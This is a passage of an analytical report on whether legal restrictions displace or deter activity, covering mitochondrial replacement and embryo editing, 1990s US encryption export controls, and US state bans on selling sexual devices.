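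John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, used mitochondrial replacement for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. His team prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where, he said, "there are no rules". The boy was born in April 2016, so he was conceived in the summer of 2015, months before Congress passed the rider that people often cite as the cause. At that point, an older FDA requirement that clinics ask for permission kept the treatment out of the United States. The congressional rider then removed any prospect of getting that permission.

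In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique, but clinics elsewhere continued to use it. By then a clinic in Kyiv had used a version of it to treat infertility, a much larger market than mitochondrial disease. In November 2026 a summary of an investigation by STAT, a health news site, reported that clinics in countries without regulation were routinely offering it to foreign patients. Fertility doctors have promoted it to many people outside the families at risk of mitochondrial disease, without evidence that it helps them.

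Britain, by contrast, legalised the technique in 2015 for families at risk of serious mitochondrial disease, and the regulator gave a Newcastle clinic the first licence in 2017. The Newcastle team reported eight births in July 2025. Progress has been slow, but doctors chose the patients for medical reasons and are following the children's health. The American restriction did not stop the technique, and some of the work went to places where nobody has to keep such records.

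We don't know how many of the travelling patients are American, though Zhang's first patients were not. Without the rider, some American patients might have had treatment at home. Clinics in Ukraine and elsewhere might have opened even without the US ban, because patients in many countries want the treatment. The case shows that a banned fertility treatment can move abroad easily, but not how much of the foreign trade the US ban created.

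Mitochondrial replacement probably moved sooner than embryo editing because it was easier. It uses skills that good fertility laboratories already have, and it doesn't require anyone to check thousands of possible editing errors. If editing becomes as dependable as mitochondrial replacement, the same clinics would be obvious places to offer it. Origin Genomics says it will offer mitochondrial replacement in the United States if new legislation allows it, and notes that Britain and Australia already permit it.

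### Embryo screening and treatment for existing patients

Much more money has gone into editing the genes of people already alive. In June 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly agreed to pay up to $1.3 billion for Verve Therapeutics, which was testing base editing in adults with high cholesterol. One of Verve's main targets was PCSK9, the cholesterol gene that the Columbia team edited in embryos. That maximum price was more than 40 times what Preventive had raised. The price of a company is not new spending on research, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

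Embryo screening has also attracted large investments. Fertility clinics can test embryos for genetic disease and implant a healthy one. In 2021 the Swedish company Vitrolife agreed to buy Igenomix, a Spanish firm that does these tests, for €1.25 billion. Newer firms that predict traits such as height and intelligence are smaller. One of them, Nucleus Genomics, had raised roughly $30 million by early 2025, about as much as Preventive has raised.

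For most inherited diseases, screening embryos is a very good substitute for editing them. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene, and a child falls ill only with two, each embryo has a 1 in 4 chance of having the disease. If the couple has five embryos, the chance that all five have it is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. If a single faulty copy causes the disease and only one parent carries one, that chance is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. Only couples whose embryos all have the disease need editing to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs.

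Some couples can't avoid passing on a genetic disease, for example when both parents have two faulty copies of the gene. Such couples are rare. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit from embryo editing. If a clinic charged $2 million for each, roughly the price of some gene therapies, a dozen births would bring in $24 million a year. Other countries have more such couples, including perhaps thousands in sub-Saharan Africa at risk of having children with sickle cell disease, but few could pay close to that price.

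Amato would eventually extend editing to women who produce only a few embryos. With two embryos and a disease caused by a single faulty copy of a gene, there is a 1 in 4 chance that neither embryo is healthy. But doctors currently have to edit an embryo before it is old enough to test, so they would also edit healthy ones.

Any of this counts as substitution only if the restrictions moved money, and the dates don't support that. The first babies from screened embryos were born in 1990, before the Oviedo Convention and long before CRISPR. The three best-known companies that use CRISPR to treat patients, Editas, Intellia and CRISPR Therapeutics, all started before Congress passed the rider. Patient editing also had advantages that didn't depend on embryo law. The patients already exist, insurers may pay for their treatment, and a mistake in one patient doesn't pass to later generations.

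The ban may still have pushed some money toward patient editing. A biologist or investor interested in embryos in 2016 could see that patient editing had a route to approval and embryo editing had none. Any such shift would be invisible in the totals because patient editing was growing so fast anyway.

Screening could even bring money into editing. Nucleus will support the next stage of Egli's research, and Zimmer quotes the company calling itself "a natural pathway" for bringing such technologies into clinics. Its chief clinical officer, Nathan Treff, a co-author of the Columbia study, expects that couples could one day repair embryos they would now discard. Nucleus already has customers who want to choose among embryos, and some of them might pay to alter one. If the law changed, a screening company would be well placed to enter the market quickly.

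Editing might appeal more to people who want to enhance their children than to those who want to avoid disease, because screening can only choose among the combinations of genes that the parents produce. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that the technology was only for enhancement, since screening already deals with most disease. Egli thinks scientists might be able to edit three to five genes in one embryo, but hundreds or thousands influence a trait like intelligence. Enhancement may therefore be the most lucrative use of editing, but also the least feasible and the most frightening to the public.

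### Deterrence or delay

Judging by the sums invested, the restrictions seem to have worked for a decade. From 2015 to 2024, investors put billions into other uses of gene editing and, as far as anyone knows, almost nothing into edited babies. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider had "held a line" and allowed time for public debate.

However, the rule has not changed since 2015, so it can't explain why investors started to move towards embryo editing, or why companies appeared when they did. Better tools are the obvious candidate. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease in late 2023, around the time that Bootstrap Bio started, and in 2025 doctors announced that they had treated a baby with a base-editing therapy made specially for him. Both events made gene editing look like a practical business, though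 neither proved that embryo editing was safe.

Politics is the other possible explanation. NPR reported in 2025 that some observers expected the Trump administration to loosen the rules because it favoured deregulation and supported fertility treatment. Investors who expect repeal have a reason to enter before it comes. But Bootstrap Bio started about a year before that administration took office, so politics can't be the full explanation. Scientists' attitudes may have shifted too. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* found scientists worried that the United States was becoming more accepting of editing embryos to enhance them.

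In the Baylis survey, 31 of the 106 countries had no clear prohibition on pregnancies from edited embryos, yet no company is known to have built a business in any of them before 2025. Law alone is therefore unlikely to have kept investors away. Many of those countries lack advanced fertility research, and any company there would have had the same unreliable tools and faced the same opposition from scientists as companies elsewhere.

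He Jiankui's experiment supports the opposite conclusion. It showed that by 2018 one small team could bring an edited embryo to birth with a tool that most experts thought unsafe. If his only punishment had been criticism at conferences, others might have copied him. His prison sentence and the new Chinese law probably deterred some people who did not care about professional norms. We can't easily tell how many, but even a few could have produced more edited children.

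The restrictions probably prevented some reckless attempts and made an already unattractive investment even less attractive. They probably did not hold back a large industry, because for most of the period the product did not work and screening served nearly all of the patients. A stronger test of their effect is beginning now, with better tools, wealthy backers and the rider still in force. Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, quotes Preventive's co-founder, Lucas Harrington, as saying that editing embryos could become "one of the most important health technologies of the century", if it proves safe. Investors who agree may be willing to wait several years for the law to change.

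The closures of 2025 and 2026 don't settle the matter. The Center for Genetics and Society carried a report that Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics had blamed money and internal conflict. A shortage of money would be consistent with the ban scaring off investors, but Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) had reported that Bootstrap was raising funds just as Silicon Valley's very rich were taking an interest in the field, and Preventive raised $30 million within months. Manhattan's co-founder Eriona Hysolli attributed her split with Tie to an entity that Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, while Tie called it a matter of corporate governance. The entity may have been connected to working outside the United States, but companies also use the Cayman Islands for ordinary financial reasons. Tie was back in business by March, and Stein (2026),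 in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, found her in September tending the cells on which Origin Genomics was testing its method.

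## Market surveys: US export controls on encryption

Unlike the companies that hope to edit embryos, which have nothing to sell yet, encryption companies already had products and customers by the early 1990s, when American firms were campaigning against export limits. Both sides could therefore argue about an existing market. Between 1993 and 2016, researchers repeatedly counted the encryption products available around the world. Their counts are good evidence that people abroad could get strong encryption without buying from American companies, but much weaker evidence that this was because of the US export rules.

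### From munitions licences to open sale

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and anyone with enough computing power can find it by trying every possibility. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (Denning 1997) describes how a Berkeley student found a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours, using 250 computers that together tested 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate, trying every 56-bit key would take about 82 years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that it could break a 56-bit key for less than $250,000.

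The US government treated encryption as a weapon. Until 1983 every export needed its own State Department licence, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996). Officials could refuse on broad grounds of national interest, sometimes for secret reasons, and companies could not challenge a refusal in court. In 1992 the government agreed with software publishers to approve mass-market programs quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. The Council's committee could find no analytical basis for that limit and concluded that it was probably a political compromise. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could usually get permission for longer keys.

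The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the rules then loosened. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, in which a third party holds a spare key that the authorities can obtain. The government dropped that condition in 1998. The rules of January 2000 let companies sell retail products with keys of any length, after a technical review, everywhere except seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism.

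The export controls never limited domestic use, so they took away companies' foreign customers but left their research mostly unaffected. The stem cell policy did roughly the opposite, withholding research money without restricting sales.

The National Research Council concluded that the export controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let officials monitor and influence what companies were developing. The government was not trying to stop encryption permanently, and such controls can succeed for some years even if foreign companies eventually catch up.

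### Counting products

The Software Publishers Association, an American trade body, commissioned the first worldwide survey of encryption products in May 1993. Its team collected brochures, trade articles and tips from experts, and telephoned companies when the technical details were unclear. Walker (1993) presented the results to a House subcommittee that October. The team found 264 foreign products for encrypting text, files or data, made in 21 countries. Of these, 123 used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit American standard. The team also ordered programs from companies in Britain, Germany, Denmark, Israel and Russia, which shipped them within a few days.

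Walker's company, Trusted Information Systems, continued the survey until December 1997. George Washington University then updated the foreign half. For *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) posted requests for information to internet mailing lists, searched trade publications and found most of the new entries through web searches. By then there were 805 foreign products from 35 countries, made or distributed by 512 foreign companies. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than DES.

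Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, tried to repeat the 1999 survey. They asked readers of Schneier's security blog and newsletter for suggestions, then searched app stores, software repositories and existing lists. They found 865 products, 546 of them foreign. Their list included very few of the products from 1999.

| Date of count | Foreign products | American products | American share |
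|---|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | 264 | 288 | 52% |
| December 1996 | 570 | 823 | 59% |
| December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 59% |
| May 1999 | 805 | Not recounted | – |
| February 2016 | 546 | 304 | 35% (15 products had no known country) |

People with a stake in the dispute did much of the counting. Walker's company sold encryption software it could not export. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey, and two of the survey's authors worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. But the surveys listed the products by name, so critics could check the counts. The more serious problems concern what a product count can measure.

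### Would the foreign products have existed anyway?

The controls probably had little to do with many of the foreign products. The US government had published DES in 1977, so programmers anywhere could write their own versions, and researchers in Switzerland and Japan had designed other ciphers. According to Denning, Americans made about 75% of the general-purpose software on foreign markets, but markets for encryption software tended to be more national. The controls could explain some of that difference, but so could buyers' reluctance to trust a foreign supplier with something so sensitive.

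The controls predated the commercial market, so nobody can compare foreign output before and after they began. The American share of encryption products rose from 52% to 59% between 1993 and 1997, while the controls were in force, and was 35% in 2016, 16 years after the government relaxed them. If the controls had been the main influence on this share, it should have been low in the 1990s and recovered later.

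That doesn't prove the controls were harmless, because the surveys are hard to compare. The American home market was growing quickly in the 1990s, which would have raised the number of American products with or without controls. Hoffman and colleagues mainly looked for new products and checked only some of the old entries, so their total may include discontinued products. Schneier and colleagues call both the 1999 total and their own total lower bounds. They also point out that by 2016 many more people worldwide had studied cryptography and could build on ready-made code. Of the foreign products they found, 44% were free.

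A count also gives a program with 20 users the same weight as one with 20 million. When Walker's team presented its results in 1993, a government representative replied that officials needed to know the products' effect on the market. This was a reasonable request, though Walker saw it as a delaying tactic.

The foreign products also varied in quality. The National Research Council read the brochures and manuals for some of them and found serious flaws. One British product accepted a key of a single character, which an attacker could guess at once. The Council doubted that comparable American products were better on average. But Trusted Information Systems had physical copies of fewer than 10% of the products on its list, so the quality of most of them was unknown.

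Products that existed only because of the controls are much better evidence of displacement. Under the controls, foreign users of American web browsers got a version with 40-bit keys, and foreign companies sold software to strengthen its encryption. One such product, SafePassage, sat between a 40-bit browser and a website and encrypted the traffic with a 128-bit key. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a similar product called WebSecure.

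The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Hoffman and colleagues quote a US advisory committee that credited Brokat with half of the European internet banking market by 1998. Encryption brought in at most 10% of Brokat's revenue, so American companies may have lost a good deal of other business along with the encryption sales.

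Other foreign successes had less to do with the controls. The Israeli company Check Point led the world market for firewalls, which block unwanted network traffic, with a 23% share in 1997. But it earned 45% of its revenue in early 1999 in the United States, where customers could also buy strong encryption from American companies.

### Use of encryption abroad

Most people get encryption as part of another product, such as a browser or an email program, and the controls seem to have worked better on these products. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from any foreign manufacturer. The National Research Council concluded that American controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, because American companies dominated the software market and foreign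 ones had not filled the gap.

That looks more like deterrence than displacement, at least for a few years. But the Council also observed that few people used encryption in the United States, where any strength was legal, so low use abroad could reflect a lack of interest in security as much as a lack of products. The American market is a poor comparison, though, because the controls also affected what companies sold at home.

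Technically skilled people could get strong encryption despite the controls. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) for encrypting email, and somebody else posted it to an internet discussion group. Copies soon spread around the world. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. In another case, the State Department allowed people to export a book containing printed encryption code, but not a floppy disk with the same code.

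The Council thought hardware would be easier to control, because people can copy software perfectly and send it abroad over a telephone line. The failure to contain PGP is therefore weak evidence about controls on physical goods, such as today's limits on AI chips.

### Forecasts of lost sales

American companies said the controls would cost them billions. The National Research Council collected several estimates, and the Congressional Research Service reported a later one from the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank.

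| Source of estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6–9 billion | Revenue at risk |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $3–6 billion | Encryption sales at risk in 2000 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $30–60 billion | Sales of associated computer systems at risk in 2000 |
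| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | $35–96 billion | Losses to the whole US economy by 2002 if the policy continued |

Only one of these figures is for losses that had already happened, and it is by far the smallest. Most of the others are for revenue that companies might lose, and a company rarely loses all the revenue it has at risk.

The Council tried to measure the market that the controls affected, rather than the loss itself, but could not do so to within a factor of 100. Its figures ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year for sales of specialised security products to many tens of billions for all the hardware and software that might include encryption.

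Part of the difficulty was deciding what to count as a lost sale, an idea the Council called "intrinsically soft". A foreign bank that bought a computer network from a German company might have wanted stronger encryption than an American company could export, or it might have liked the German price, and it had no reason to tell the losing bidder which. If encryption was the reason, the American company lost the sale of the whole network, even though encryption was a small part of its value. Walker described a computer company that lost two sales in Western Europe, together worth about $80 million, because it could not export the encryption in the system. Some customers never asked American companies for a bid, so nobody could record the loss.

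Official figures had the opposite weakness. Officials told the Council that they approved nearly all applications, but companies replied that they discussed their products with the government first and did not apply if told to expect a refusal.

The forecasts were never properly tested. The Economic Strategy Institute had assumed that the limits would continue, but the government lifted most of them in January 2000. The technology slump of 2001 also makes sales in the next few years hard to interpret. In the longer term, American companies don't seem to have lost their lead. Schneier and colleagues found in 2016 that the US still produced more encryption products than any other country, including the most widely used ones. Their survey came too late to show whether companies lost a few years of sales in the 1990s, but its findings are hard to reconcile with the industry's warnings that competitors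 would permanently take over.

Those warnings were reasonable when companies made them. The Council noted that an organisation seldom replaces software once its staff depend on it, so an early loss could last. It also cited a study of American export embargoes on aircraft and jet engine technology. Those embargoes had encouraged foreign manufacturers to build relationships with airlines in the affected countries, which could give them an advantage even after the US lifted the controls. The Council thought foreign competitors might appear more easily in software because software companies need less capital than aircraft manufacturers. But it accepted that the historical evidence showed a correlation and did not prove that controls had created the competition.

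The dispute fits the prediction that an industry with existing sales will lobby hard. Americans for Computer Privacy had more than 100 member companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had 257 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, more than half its members. Congress never passed it, but the Clinton administration announced that September that it would relax the controls.

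### Work that moved abroad

Several American companies arranged for people abroad to write the software that they could not export. The British Ministry of Defence was interested in an email security product from Trusted Information Systems, but the company could not export it because it used DES. The company got permission to export a 40-bit version, but found no customer at home or abroad who would accept such a short key. Its London office then hired British scientists to write a new version from the same public specifications. Stephen Walker, the company's president, told Congress that the main effect of the controls was to move American jobs abroad.

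Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, used a similar method for PGP. In March 1998 it announced that a Swiss company had developed a version from specifications in a book by Zimmermann, according to the Congressional Research Service. The book was legal to export, and Network Associates gave the Swiss company no technical help. A Dutch company sold the result under the PGP name.

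The best-documented move was by RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company and one of the loudest critics of the controls. In January 1999, after months of talks with the Commerce Department, it announced a subsidiary in Brisbane. According to American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley* (1999), the Australian products could not contain American technology, and no American employee could work on them. In return, RSA could sell keys of any length abroad without a special licence. Tech Monitor reported that RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, saw moving production offshore as the only way to compete with rivals such as Baltimore.

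In Australia, RSA hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had already written SSLeay, a free program that implemented the encryption standard used by web browsers. They had posted the first version online in 1995. Because SSLeay came from Australia, programmers in other countries could use it without worrying about American export law, and RSA based its first Australian product on it. The controls probably did help this foreign project attract users before an American company hired its developers.

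These moves involved costs that ordinary offshoring does not. A company seeking cheaper labour can send its existing code abroad with a few experienced staff. RSA could send neither, so it had to buy or rebuild what it already owned. Free software has almost no such costs. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, successor projects continued in France, Germany and Tanzania.

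The 1990s limits can't explain every later move. Silent Circle, a company that sells encrypted communications, moved its headquarters from the US to Switzerland in 2014, fourteen years after those limits ended.

### Weaker products at home

Most of the export controls' effects inside the United States came from companies' decisions to avoid making two versions of a product. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Writing a second version with a shorter key cost relatively little, but the company also had to market, distribute and support it.

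Netscape sold a version of its browser with strong encryption to Americans in shops and offered a 40-bit version for anyone to download. Most Americans took the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped one version of its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide, with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not bother.

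The controls also affected products they did not cover. Companies could freely export software that only checked a user's identity, since it kept nothing secret. But one company told the Council it had removed all cryptography from a product, including the identity checks, because it expected trouble with the export rules. The Council thought small companies without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

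The surveys don't show the lost security features, because they count a product with weak encryption as one product and leave out products with none. Losing these features may have affected most software users more than the growth of foreign competitors did. The government could not lawfully have ordered this deterrence under the export rules, which did not limit domestic use.

### Restraints on academic cryptography

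The export rules covered technical information as well as products, which brought them closer to a restriction on research. In February 1980 the State Department told cryptographers in published guidance that they needed approval before disclosing controlled technical information to foreigners, even in an academic talk or an informal discussion. The guidance exempted basic theory and publication inside the United States, but it covered algorithms with "advanced cryptologic application". Researchers who were unsure could ask the department for a quick opinion.

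A strict reading of the export rules would have made many international conferences illegal. According to the National Research Council, the government seldom enforced these rules, but their vagueness could still put people at risk without their knowledge. Denning wrote that by 1997 professors could lecture, publish and admit foreign students without a licence. They needed one only to send encryption software abroad in electronic form, which included posting it on the internet.

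Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged that remaining limit in 1995 because he wanted to publish the code for a cipher he had designed. A federal judge ruled that computer code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in May 1999, a few months before the government announced it would relax the rules. Other courts reached different conclusions in similar cases.

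There is little evidence that the rules drove cryptographers out of the field. Academic research on cryptography flourished in the late 1970s, partly because researchers suspected that the NSA had weakened DES. But nobody appears to have compared American cryptography papers with those in a similar unrestricted subject, so the rules may have discouraged some research without anyone noticing.

By 2000 other countries had plenty of cryptographic talent. That October the US government chose a cipher by two Belgian researchers to replace DES, and most of the competing designs also came from outside the US. The export controls may not have caused this, because cryptography was by then an international academic subject that people abroad could have entered for the same reasons as Americans.

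### Money, people and locations

Nobody seems to have measured how the export controls affected investment. The surveys counted products and companies, and the industry's forecasts were about sales. A direct test would need investment figures for encryption companies and for makers of similar software that the controls did not cover. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that future research combine their counts with economic data to separate the effects of regulation from those of the internet's growth.

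The company records do show some American money going abroad. RSA paid for its Brisbane laboratory, and in 1996 it announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund encryption research by Chinese government scientists. The available accounts do not give the amounts or show whether RSA cut its research at home. It may have had no reason to, because its American business was growing. In January 1997 it expected more than 100 million copies of its encryption software to be in use within months.

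American specialists did not move abroad with the investment, although the theory predicted that they would be more likely to move than investors. The export rules discouraged them because the rules covered an American's knowledge as well as American code, so an American engineer in Brisbane would have brought the product back under US control. One large bank told the National Research Council that a single US citizen working on its software in England could have the same effect. The rules also discouraged foreign specialists from moving to the United States, where they needed a licence to work on encryption for American companies until the government announced the end of that requirement in September 1999. A country that restricts its citizens' help as well as its exports can therefore keep its specialists from taking the work abroad, but companies may respond by hiring foreigners.

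The evidence of displacement is clearest in where development took place. Trusted Information Systems, Network Associates and RSA kept their headquarters in the United States but sent work on strong encryption products for export to Britain, Switzerland and Australia. Some of that work stayed abroad after the rules changed. According to Computerworld's *Brisbane lab meets RSA's global market*, RSA was still developing most of its programming toolkits in Australia after the 2001 slump, although it could by then have exported the same software from California.

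## Court and sales records: state bans on sexual devices

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, eight American states made it a crime to sell devices for sexual stimulation. People there could still own and use them, and sellers in most other states stayed in business. Because the trade already existed, these laws mainly show how shops, customers and investors respond when a government closes a small part of a large market.

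### What the laws forbid

Texas passed its obscenity law in 1973 and extended it to sexual devices in 1979, according to Judge Reavley's opinion in *Reliable Consultants, Inc. v. Earle* (2008). The law covers any device designed or marketed mainly for sexual stimulation. It bans "promoting" such a device, which includes making, selling, giving, lending, mailing and advertising it. The law presumes that anyone who has six or more intends to promote them. The maximum penalty is two years in jail. Since 1993, defendants have been able to avoid conviction by proving a genuine medical, psychiatric, judicial, legislative or law enforcement purpose.

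Alabama's 1998 law is narrower. As Judge Birch explained in *Williams v. Attorney General of Alabama* (2004), it forbids only sales, so a resident may give a device away. Shops may sell ordinary massagers, even though customers can use them sexually. The law's exemptions are similar to those in Texas but also cover science and education.

### The courts

Sellers and their customers challenged most of these laws, with mixed results:

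| State | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | State supreme court, 1977; federal appeals court, 2006 | Upheld, then struck down |
| Colorado | State supreme court, 1985 | Struck down |
| Texas | State's highest criminal court, 1985; federal appeals court, 2008 | Upheld, then struck down |
| Kansas | State supreme court, 1990 | Struck down |
| Louisiana | State supreme court, 2000 | Struck down |
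| Mississippi | State supreme court, 2004 | Upheld |
| Alabama | Federal appeals court, 2007; state supreme court, 2009 | Upheld |
| Virginia | No ruling by the state supreme court as of 2008 | In force in 2008 |

The American Civil Liberties Union challenged Alabama's ban in July 1998, a month after it took effect. A federal trial judge blocked enforcement in 1999, but the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, reversed that ruling in 2001. The judge blocked enforcement again in 2002, and the appeals court reversed that ruling in 2004 and upheld the law in 2007. Because the state could not enforce the ban for much of the first six years, 1998 is a poor starting date for measuring the ban's effects.

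A year later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, struck down a very similar law. The two courts disagreed about *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law against gay sex. The Eleventh Circuit held that *Lawrence* protected only conduct that was private and non-commercial, and that a state could still forbid a sale on moral grounds. The Fifth Circuit ruled by two votes to one that banning the sale of devices restricts people's freedom to use them, as it does with contraceptives, and that moral disapproval did not justify this restriction.

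Whether a sale ban limits use is also an empirical question. The Alabama customers who sued acknowledged already owning several devices, but they may have bought them before the ban.

The Texas ban is still in the penal code. Gilden and Rajec note in *Pleasure Patents* (2022) that Texas state courts declined to follow the Fifth Circuit, but 404 Media reported in 2025 that the ban was considered unenforceable. Gilden and Rajec thought only Alabama was actively enforcing such a law by 2022.

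In 2025, Texas legislators considered Hickland's *H.B. No. 1549*, which would have limited sales of sexual devices to sexually oriented businesses, with a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. It died in committee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Maybe the Texas Legislature Doesn’t Totally Hate Sex After All* (2025). The Free Speech Coalition's *Texas HB 1549* notes that the bill would have stopped sales at chains such as Walmart, Target and CVS. The bill was written as if sex shops could legally sell these devices, although the penal code still forbids anyone to sell them.

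### New labels and out-of-state orders

A device's legal status depended partly on how the seller marketed it, so the easiest response to the ban was to change the label. The Austin Chronicle's *Is That a Perfectly Legal, Anatomically Correct Condom Education Model* (2000) describes Texas shops that sold the devices as tools for teaching condom use. Buyers promised to use them that way, but the shops did not expect to enforce the promise. Hallie Lieberman, a journalist who sold sex toys in Texas in the early 2000s, told 404 Media that sellers claimed the products were for medical purposes. The practice is much older than the state bans. Gilden and Rajec recount that the Sears catalogue advertised vibrators as household appliances in the early 20th century, which kept them out of trouble under the obscenity laws of the time.

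Customers still got the same product, so this was not substitution. But a seller who relied on a false label could not explain what the product was for, and the Texas ban seems to have suppressed advice more than sales. In 2003 police in Burleson, Texas, arrested Joanne Webb, who sold devices at parties in private homes, after she advised two undercover officers posing as a couple. FindLaw's *Is There a Constitutional Right to Promote the Use of Sex Toys* reports that Texas shops sold the same kind of goods as "novelty items" and gave no information about their use. Also in 2003, officers in El Paso arrested a shop clerk who had explained how a vibrator worked, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *State of Texas v. Acosta*.

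It also limited what cautious shops would stock. In *Dildos No Longer a Hard Sell*, Smith (2008) reports that staff at Dreamers, a Texas chain, spent years explaining to customers why the chain could not sell many of the products they asked for. The owners sued after police arrested clerks at other shops. Ten weeks after they won, their Austin shop was fully stocked. Dreamers could fill its shelves so quickly because manufacturers elsewhere had never stopped making the goods.

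Texans could also order from other states. PHE, a North Carolina company that trades as Adam & Eve, had no shops in Texas but sold to customers there online and by mail. The Texas law also covered mailing and delivery, and PHE told the Fifth Circuit that it feared prosecution if it sold or advertised more in the state. Some retail business probably moved from Texas to North Carolina, but nobody seems to have published figures showing how much. Many customers might have preferred to buy by post even without the ban.

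Prosecutions appear to have been rare, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Webb. But Gilden and Rajec describe "numerous undercover sting operations", which nobody seems to have counted, and published court decisions mostly omit cases that ended in a guilty plea or dropped charges. A small number of prosecutions also doesn't prove that a law had little effect, since police have no reason to visit a shop that obeys it. Dreamers' limited stock before 2008 suggests that an occasional arrest was enough to influence a business with something to lose.

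### Why manufacturers had little reason to move

The four states that still had bans in 2008 contained about 13% of the US population. A manufacturer that lost every sale in those states would have kept about 87% of its American market, and relabelling and mail order reduced the actual loss. It could also design and test products in any other state. With so little revenue at stake, it had no strong reason to develop a different product or move its research abroad.

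Texas was a partial exception because its ban covered manufacturing. But a Texas manufacturer could have moved to a neighbouring state and kept most of its customers, suppliers and investors. That would have been much easier than the moves abroad that encryption companies made, and it would not have affected the national industry.

Federal prosecutors posed a greater threat to national distributors. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that juries should judge obscenity by local standards. According to Gilden and Rajec, the Federal Bureau of Investigation used this ruling to pursue charges in conservative places such as Utah, Kentucky and North Carolina against companies that sold nationwide. In the 1980s federal officials threatened to prosecute PHE in several districts unless it cut back its business across the country and left Utah entirely. In 1990 a federal court found that PHE could probably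 prove the government had acted in bad faith. PHE survived, but such cases made the business more expensive to run anywhere in the country, which a state sales ban could not do.

### Patents

Patents are the best available record of invention in this field. Gilden and Rajec collected all 426 that the US patent office had classified as genital massagers or devices for improving intercourse, from the first in 1932 to the end of 2018. The annual averages follow from their totals:

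| Period | Patents | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 8 | Under 1 |
| 1970–1979 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 1980–1989 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1990–1999 | 47 | 4.7 |
| 2000–2009 | 117 | 11.7 |
| 2010–2018 | 229 | 25.4 |

U.S. patenting of sexual devices more than quadrupled in the 1990s, when Alabama passed its ban and several other state bans were still in force. It kept rising after the Texas ban was struck down in 2008. The bans did not stop Americans from inventing these devices or foreigners from patenting theirs in the United States.

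The figures can't show whether there would have been even more patents without the bans. Over these decades, total American patenting also rose, though much more slowly, and attitudes to sex changed. The drop in the 1980s is only three patents, too few to mean anything.

Relabelling also complicates the count, which leaves out inventions that the patent office classified under a non-sexual purpose, including the earliest commercial vibrators. Inventors who once described a device as a general massager could later state its sexual purpose, so part of the increase may come from franker descriptions. Companies may also want patents for reasons other than protecting an invention. *Illegal Sex Toy Patents* (Price, 2021) suggests that a patent might serve as a sign of government approval or as something to show investors.

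American courts had long held that immoral inventions did not qualify for patents, but a federal appeals court largely abandoned that doctrine in 1999. Gilden and Rajec found no break at that point in the number of patents on sexual devices or in how inventors described them. The change made little practical difference because patent examiners had already been approving such devices for decades.

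### Banks, payment firms and investors

Companies in this sector also have trouble getting money and basic services from other businesses, even where their products are legal. For *Vice Capital*, Jennings and Krawiec (2025) conducted 42 interviews with founders, investors and professional advisers about start-ups in stigmatised industries such as pornography, cannabis, gambling and sexual products.

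Venture capital funds invest money that belongs to pension funds, universities and other institutions. Some of these institutions use their contracts to forbid certain investments, and an objection from one institution can keep the whole fund out of an industry. Fund managers also avoid companies that might embarrass their backers, even when the contract allows the investment, because they hope to raise money from the same backers again. When they raise a new fund, they often copy the old restrictions into the new contract.

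Early investors then have to consider whether later ones will take part. One person told Jennings and Krawiec that several investors had refused to invest in a company because they expected such clauses to block its next funding round. An investor with no moral objection may therefore stay out because others object.

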